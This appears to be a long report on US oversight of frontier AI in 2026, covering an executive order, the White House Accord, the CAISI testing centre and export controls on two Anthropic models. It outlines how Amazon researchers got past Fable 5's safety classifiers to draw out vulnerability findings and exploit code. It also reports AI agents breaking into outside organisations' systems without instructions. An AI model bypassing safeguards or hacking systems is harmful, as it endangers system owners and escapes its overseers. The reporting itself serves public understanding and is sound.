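The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, such as the operators of power grids or hospitals, whom the developer and the government choose together. Press reports often wrongly described it as a period before public release, which might come much later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would be within the terms.

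The agencies test abilities directly, which avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But the benchmarks cover only cyberattack, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The access period also depends on a planned release, so it leaves out models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a compulsory licence, permit or prior clearance for new models. It does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The government used one of those powers before the end of June, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models.

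### How the May draft became the June order

Trump had been due to sign a version of this order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo published the full text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

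That much is well documented. For what happened behind the scenes there are mainly anonymous sources, and they don't agree.

According to most accounts, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, played the leading part. Officials had believed that he supported the order, but he called the president without the staff's knowledge, either the night before or the morning of the ceremony. One official told reporters that Sacks "derailed it". Politico reported, according to Gizmodo, that Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might eventually become mandatory.

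*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies the order would have affected, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk publicly called a similar Washington Post report false and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* All accounts agree that the conversations took place, but they differ by a few hours on the timing. The calls could have influenced the decision only if they came before it.

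People familiar with the matter told Semafor that industry opponents of the order had also found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council, which advises the president, and in Vice President JD Vance's office. But the industry was divided. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported the order, while according to other reports, companies asked for a 14-day access period instead of the 90 days in the draft.

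There are more mundane explanations too, and Trump may have needed very little persuading. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". People in the industry asked what the Treasury knew about software flaws, and whether a company could still share a model with allied governments' testers during the 90 days. Politico reported that the chief executives could not all attend and would have sent deputies.

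The order was revived within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relies on unnamed officials, credits the revival to Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off a framework indefinitely, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night, believing that enough of the industry would accept it.

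The signed order is almost word for word the same as the leaked draft, apart from two changes. The access period fell from 90 days to 30. The signed order also names the Commerce Secretary among the officials to be consulted, while the draft named only the head of an agency within that department.

This comparison corrects some of the anonymous accounts. The May draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models, and it already contained the bar on licensing. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, as well as the shorter period. Sacks may have defended the features already in the May draft against officials who wanted compulsory testing, but he did not add them in the last fortnight. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of a still earlier draft that would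 have made review mandatory. If those reports are right, the largest concession came before 21 May, and the press has said far less about who obtained it than about the telephone calls.

In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks said that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was important because companies could fit a 30-day review alongside their other release preparations and so lose no time. A shorter review also means testers have fewer models to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at once under a 90-day review and about two under a 30-day review. But a shorter review leaves less time to repair whatever the tests uncover, and a serious flaw in widely used software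 can take longer than a month to fix.

The episode fits the research on lobbying fairly well. A person close to the president could halt an order that several departments had agreed on. But a coalition that included the chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary restored most of it, much as Mahoney and Baumgartner would expect of a side that includes senior officials.

### The framework that nobody published

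The agencies' 60 days ended at the start of August. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but declined to say what was in it. The next day officials described it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies the government was considering whether to include open models. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. But the framework was built around a period of restricted access, which makes little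 sense for a model that its developer plans to give away.

The benchmarks and thresholds are secret, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A published test of hacking skill would show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The procedure is also secret, which is much harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms officials had not briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about the framework.

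The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the reviews are or how many developers take part.

### The White House Accord

By September, AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers, and Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for AI development to slow down, so Trump invited people from the industry to lunch.

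The guests on 29 September included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Vance, Bessent and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, attended for the government. The Associated Press named no one from an independent testing body or a public-interest group.

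Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out, each company promised four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
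2. An internal team to make sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

This goes further than the June order in that the controls apply during training and to more dangers than cyberattack. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which was the pressing problem at the time.

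However, the results go to the company's own board. The signatories did not promise to send the auditor's report to the government or publish it, and the accord contains no penalties, no audit standards and no rule on who chooses the auditor. Trump called it "morally binding". In Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies marking only their own.

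The pledge might still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has pursued firms that broke public promises about privacy. A developer that announced an independent audit and never had one done would risk similar action. But whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, so it would be difficult to prove that a company's were not.

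Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the document, called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows for both views, since it says that turning the four steps into law may make sense later.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate AI policy across the government. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a former Wall Street lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. Vance and Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), as are the chair of the Federal Trade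 Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so the report is due at about the beginning of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, adds that the Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and will recommend ways to strengthen its response "under existing authorities". The Force therefore has no new power over developers. It could still be useful, because nobody in the government had clear responsibility for collecting reports of such incidents, and the Force's members run agencies that have legal powers.

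Trump promised wider consultation this time. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It is uncertain how much influence these groups will have. Sacks and Huang still advise the president directly, and Huang's company would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

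### The argument over voluntary oversight

The administration argues that a compulsory review would delay American models but not Chinese ones. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because the country that leads in AI can deal with the dangers on its own terms instead of having to live with what its adversaries build. Trump adds that the country already has "regulation" in the form of the Justice Department and the FBI, which can prosecute anyone who misuses the technology.

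Voluntary arrangements have also produced some results. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without being ordered to. On 28 September OpenAI held back the model Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's own safety tests. Neither company had to wait for an agency to write a rule or for a court to hear a challenge to it.

The weakness in this record is that the companies chose the occasions. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A voluntary system works when executives agree with their safety staff, and they may not when competition is close. Criminal law is a poor substitute because the main federal computer-crime statute targets people who knowingly or intentionally break into a system, and it is unclear who would be guilty when an AI agent breaks in without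 instructions.

The China argument is stronger, but it does not justify as much as the administration claims. Thirty days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a frontier model, and Sacks himself thought a review of that length need not delay a release at all. If he was right, a compulsory review would add almost no burden for cooperative companies and would bind uncooperative ones. A better objection is that a short mandatory review could later become a long one, much as Sacks reportedly feared in May that a voluntary review would become mandatory. An agreement with China could also address the race, and WIRED reported in June that Bessent could now explore one. But Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI.

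Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want less regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. This worry is plausible because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of Claude. A company that depends on official goodwill may not feel free to decline a voluntary request. Safety campaigners share Thierer's objection to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook known only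 to technology companies "doesn't work", Fortune (2026) reported.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that pre-release review has real drawbacks and gives officials a chance to favor some companies over others. They still think it is better than having no settled process. Without one, they argue, the government gets access to models through private arrangements that vary from case to case, and it will write rules in a panic after a serious attack. They want Congress to act because a few phone calls can persuade a president to sign an order or withdraw it. The need for legislation is greater because Trump tried, in his December 2025 order, to remove the other source of binding rules, state AI laws.

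## The US government's AI testing centre

Someone in government has to test the models and interpret the results, whether developers report because the law requires it or because the president asks them to. In the United States, this has mainly been the job of CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

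### Three names

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its early work included safety research, methods for evaluating models, and guidance on topics such as red-teaming and watermarking AI-generated content. In April 2024 its team included Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models, as head of AI safety (FedScoop, *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*). A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and non-profits advised the institute.

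The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. An order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As a result, the centre received its third name within two weeks, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

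Despite its name changes, the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research much as it had under Biden, according to two people familiar with it cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in the summer of 2026. Christiano was also still there. But the official priorities are different. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on comparing American models with those of adversaries. It doesn't mention a model escaping its developer's control, the kind of incident that led to the White House Accord. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with its role as a neutral tester that other countries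 are supposed to trust.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI cannot compel developers to provide models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had relationships with it since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

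Under these agreements, a developer lets CAISI test a model before and after release, and frequently supplies a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. An ordinary model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers can't tell from its refusal whether it could have helped. They need the version with safeguards removed to measure what the model can do once somebody gets round the safeguards, and the ordinary version to measure how hard that is.

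Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing on classified systems. Developers would struggle to buy this kind of testing elsewhere, since a private firm cannot easily check a model's answers against secret knowledge about weapons. In return for providing the model, the developer gets the testers' findings and may use them to improve its product.

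No federal law requires developers to sign an agreement with CAISI, wait for the results before releasing a model, or fix the problems testers find. CAISI also has no statutory duty to test every model, finish by a certain date or publish its findings. Its total of 40 evaluations, more than one a month since its founding, shows that companies do hand over models, but it doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed its plans because of them.

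### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's published work gives a better idea of its abilities. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

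The testers ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced one of the company's own results, to check that a poor score would not be due to a mistake in their set-up. They then used nine sets of test questions, which they had committed to in advance so that they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The sets covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and six of the nine show the pattern.

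| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
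| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a level of ability and each task as a question with a level of difficulty:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

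A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most other models fail. On CAISI's reporting scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so on a task DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag by checking when American models had reached the same level, which GPT-5 had done about eight months earlier.

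DeepSeek V4 did well on the familiar public tests and much worse on the two that CAISI describes as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the public tests, which would explain part of the gap. But GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests are also too easy to separate strong models, since all three models in the table score 90% or more on them. DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they were not held out.

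The eight-month figure also depends on weighting the five fields equally. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, reports hacking separately. It matches the model's overall ability to that of an American model about six months older, but its hacking ability to that of one only four months older, and the four-month figure is the important one for an official worried about cyberattacks.

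CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out. That would fit within the 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409, at least if the testers had only one model to assess. But both evaluations were of models that were already public, and CAISI needed nobody's permission to run them. They are good evidence of CAISI's technical skill, but we can infer little from them about how much it learns from an American developer before a release.

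### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects, covered 2025 and 2026 and brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, so unless other money has replaced the loan, CAISI now has about a third less to spend than it had in the summer.

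Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger centre, assumes that a typical technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, and $10 million for about 28, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors.

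Few of the experts CAISI needs would find that salary competitive. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that such people could easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed recruiting them for "tours of duty", a few years in government between other jobs (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). This is probably realistic, but it means many testers will have come from the companies whose models they test, or will expect to work there next. IFP points out that special federal pay schemes allow higher salaries for senior researchers.

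Testing AI models is labour-intensive. Testers have to try different tools and instructions to find the most a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost up to $84 million. IFP consulted evaluation organisations and compared staffing elsewhere, but the estimate depends heavily on how much of the plan one thinks CAISI should do by itself.

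### How the centre lost standing in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House had him removed four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Hardly anyone outside a few companies has experience of building frontier models, so officials who exclude people who worked for an unpopular one will have few candidates. There is still a respectable argument against letting a company's recent employee run the body that tests its models.

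Chris Fall, a physical-sciences administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over. CAISI announced the May agreements under his leadership, and within weeks White House officials told it to take the announcement off its website while they finished the executive order. The order, signed on 2 June, put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of reviewing frontier models. A national security memorandum published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

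About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI already did.

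OpenAI sided with CAISI, discussing with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power and publishing a proposal to give it more money and duties. CAISI's testing had evidently been useful to the company. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, a civilian tester that cannot block releases, over security agencies, which might try to delay them. Its support therefore doesn't prove that CAISI's tests were demanding.

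Some Republicans objected too. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the National Security Agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models warn American businesses about unsafe products, citing among other examples NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025.

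Despite the halt, NIST published a summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. The letter may have helped, but a report on a Chinese competitor was also the easiest kind for the administration to allow. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI was not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate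 reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. Reuters, whose report on the plan was carried by CNA, also reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the two men already shared responsibility for CAISI during the months when it lost its standing.

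AP reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who would not be named.

Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the administration or companies close to it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public, "and that's not happening". The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

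Others see the change as a promotion, and AP notes the argument that working close to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. A tester whose reports reach only a laboratory director may be fully independent but have no effect, and the White House was clearly making the decisions on frontier models in 2026.

The two readings are compatible, since the same move can give the experts access to decision-makers and make it risky to disagree with them. Much depends on whether CAISI can publish a finding that the White House dislikes, or at least send it to Congress. An informal arrangement offers no protection to staff who try. It also leaves Congress unsure whom to question, because the officials directing the work are not formally responsible for it.

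### Proposed remedies

One administration created CAISI and another chose to keep it, but no statute establishes it or defines its duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do both and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

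The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him admitting that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which hold such bills to a spending ceiling that was $20 million for CAISI. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

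| Annual funding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Provided |
| Fiscal 2026 including the technology-fund loan | About $15 million | Loan period over |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Approved in committee |
| President's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | Up to $84 million | Estimate |
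| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |

An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate appropriations law has to provide it, so the bill could pass without CAISI getting more money. The administration could give CAISI more without waiting for Congress. IFP notes that NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible, and that the Commerce Department has another fund for one-off investments. Money moved to CAISI would come out of other laboratories' work, but the sums are small enough to suggest that CAISI's shortage of money is partly a choice.

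IFP also favours a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical staff. This would make recruitment easier, but it would raise the same problem as company-funded staff in Congress, in a body whose value depends on its independence from the companies.

Plans to move CAISI out of NIST have got no further than a study proposed in the bill, which would consider another office in the Commerce Department or a separate agency within it. Transformer reports that some members of the committee have discussed a different department, because Commerce exists to promote business and safety testing may get in the way of that. The Energy Department, one of the options, has supercomputers and long experience of nuclear secrets. But the security agencies' growing role has already made CAISI's work less public, and a move to the Pentagon,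 another option, would probably make it even less public. A move would also disrupt a small team's work for months.

The committee's vote is the bill's last documented step. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and it will have to be reintroduced if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier model safety but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

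### Money, authority or influence

Lack of influence seems to have been CAISI's biggest constraint in 2026. Shortly before the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June, CAISI appears to have tested one of them, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer found that this work had little effect on the decision, which a handful of presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. With a budget of $84 million, CAISI could have produced a more detailed report, but the same people would have overlooked it.

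Money still matters, for two reasons. First, CAISI may have too few testers. Transformer observes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is imperfect evidence, because findings from classified tests would not appear there, but it is what one would expect if CAISI were short of testers. Second, CAISI needs staff to gain influence. An official who has relied on its advice for a year is more likely to ask for it in a crisis, but IFP says that officials seldom get briefings on frontier AI, and that those they get are vague, because the government has too few experts to prepare them.

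CAISI's lack of legal authority over developers has mattered less so far than one might expect. The British institute cannot compel developers either, yet it seems to have more influence with its own government. The leading American developers have also been willing to hand over their models. They could become less willing if a test threatened an important release, and CAISI may soon have to compete with testers the companies choose themselves. At a White House meeting in early December, the signatories of the September accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. A developer with a favourable private audit could reasonably ask why it should also give CAISI a model, and CAISI could not legally require it to. The export control power that the government used against Anthropic in June belonged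 to a different part of the Commerce Department.

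## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export law to force two of the world's most capable AI models off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Congress wrote export law mainly to keep goods and technical secrets away from foreign adversaries, and the US government had never before explicitly restricted the release of a frontier model. It lifted the controls after 18 days.

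### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview since April.

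The US government knew about Fable 5's release in advance. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Another told Axios only that officials had not objected.

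That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

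On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. An official said these talks began early in the day and lasted hours. Anthropic's side recalls a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everybody.

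Negotiations began the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck. The talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Other terms |
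|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff | The same | In force until further notice, with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach |
| 26 June | No licence required for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Controls remain | Lutnick may adjust the requirements if circumstances change |
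| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required | Commerce may reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The approved list contained more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick attached three commitments to the final withdrawal, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026): Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks itself, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, which gave the government a say over future models as well as existing ones.

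### How serious the flaw was

The Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

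Anthropic attributes this result to how it sets its classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still cannot reach anything dangerous. The company believes the Amazon technique got only requests within this safety margin past the classifiers.

Officials still had reason to worry. Fable 5's safeguards block access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to give the public, so a bypass with a harmless result might lead to a more harmful one. The comparison with weaker models cannot rule this out, because it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The thousands of hours of failed attempts at a universal jailbreak are better evidence against this risk, though they do not prove that no such jailbreak exists.

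There is little independent evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after receiving it from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. CAISI's tests, which barely influenced the decision, seem to have taken place days before the shutdown. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the shutdown, according to Transformer.

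Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards, which had caused the alarm, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was under orders not to publish, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

The repair took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

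### How the Commerce Department used export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Usually the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether theirs is on it. A Biden-era rule had added the weights of some AI models to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule.

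Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. To cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had to make three claims:

1. The models are technology that the department may control. Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

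2. There is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get hold of them.

3. Letting a foreign national use the models is an export.

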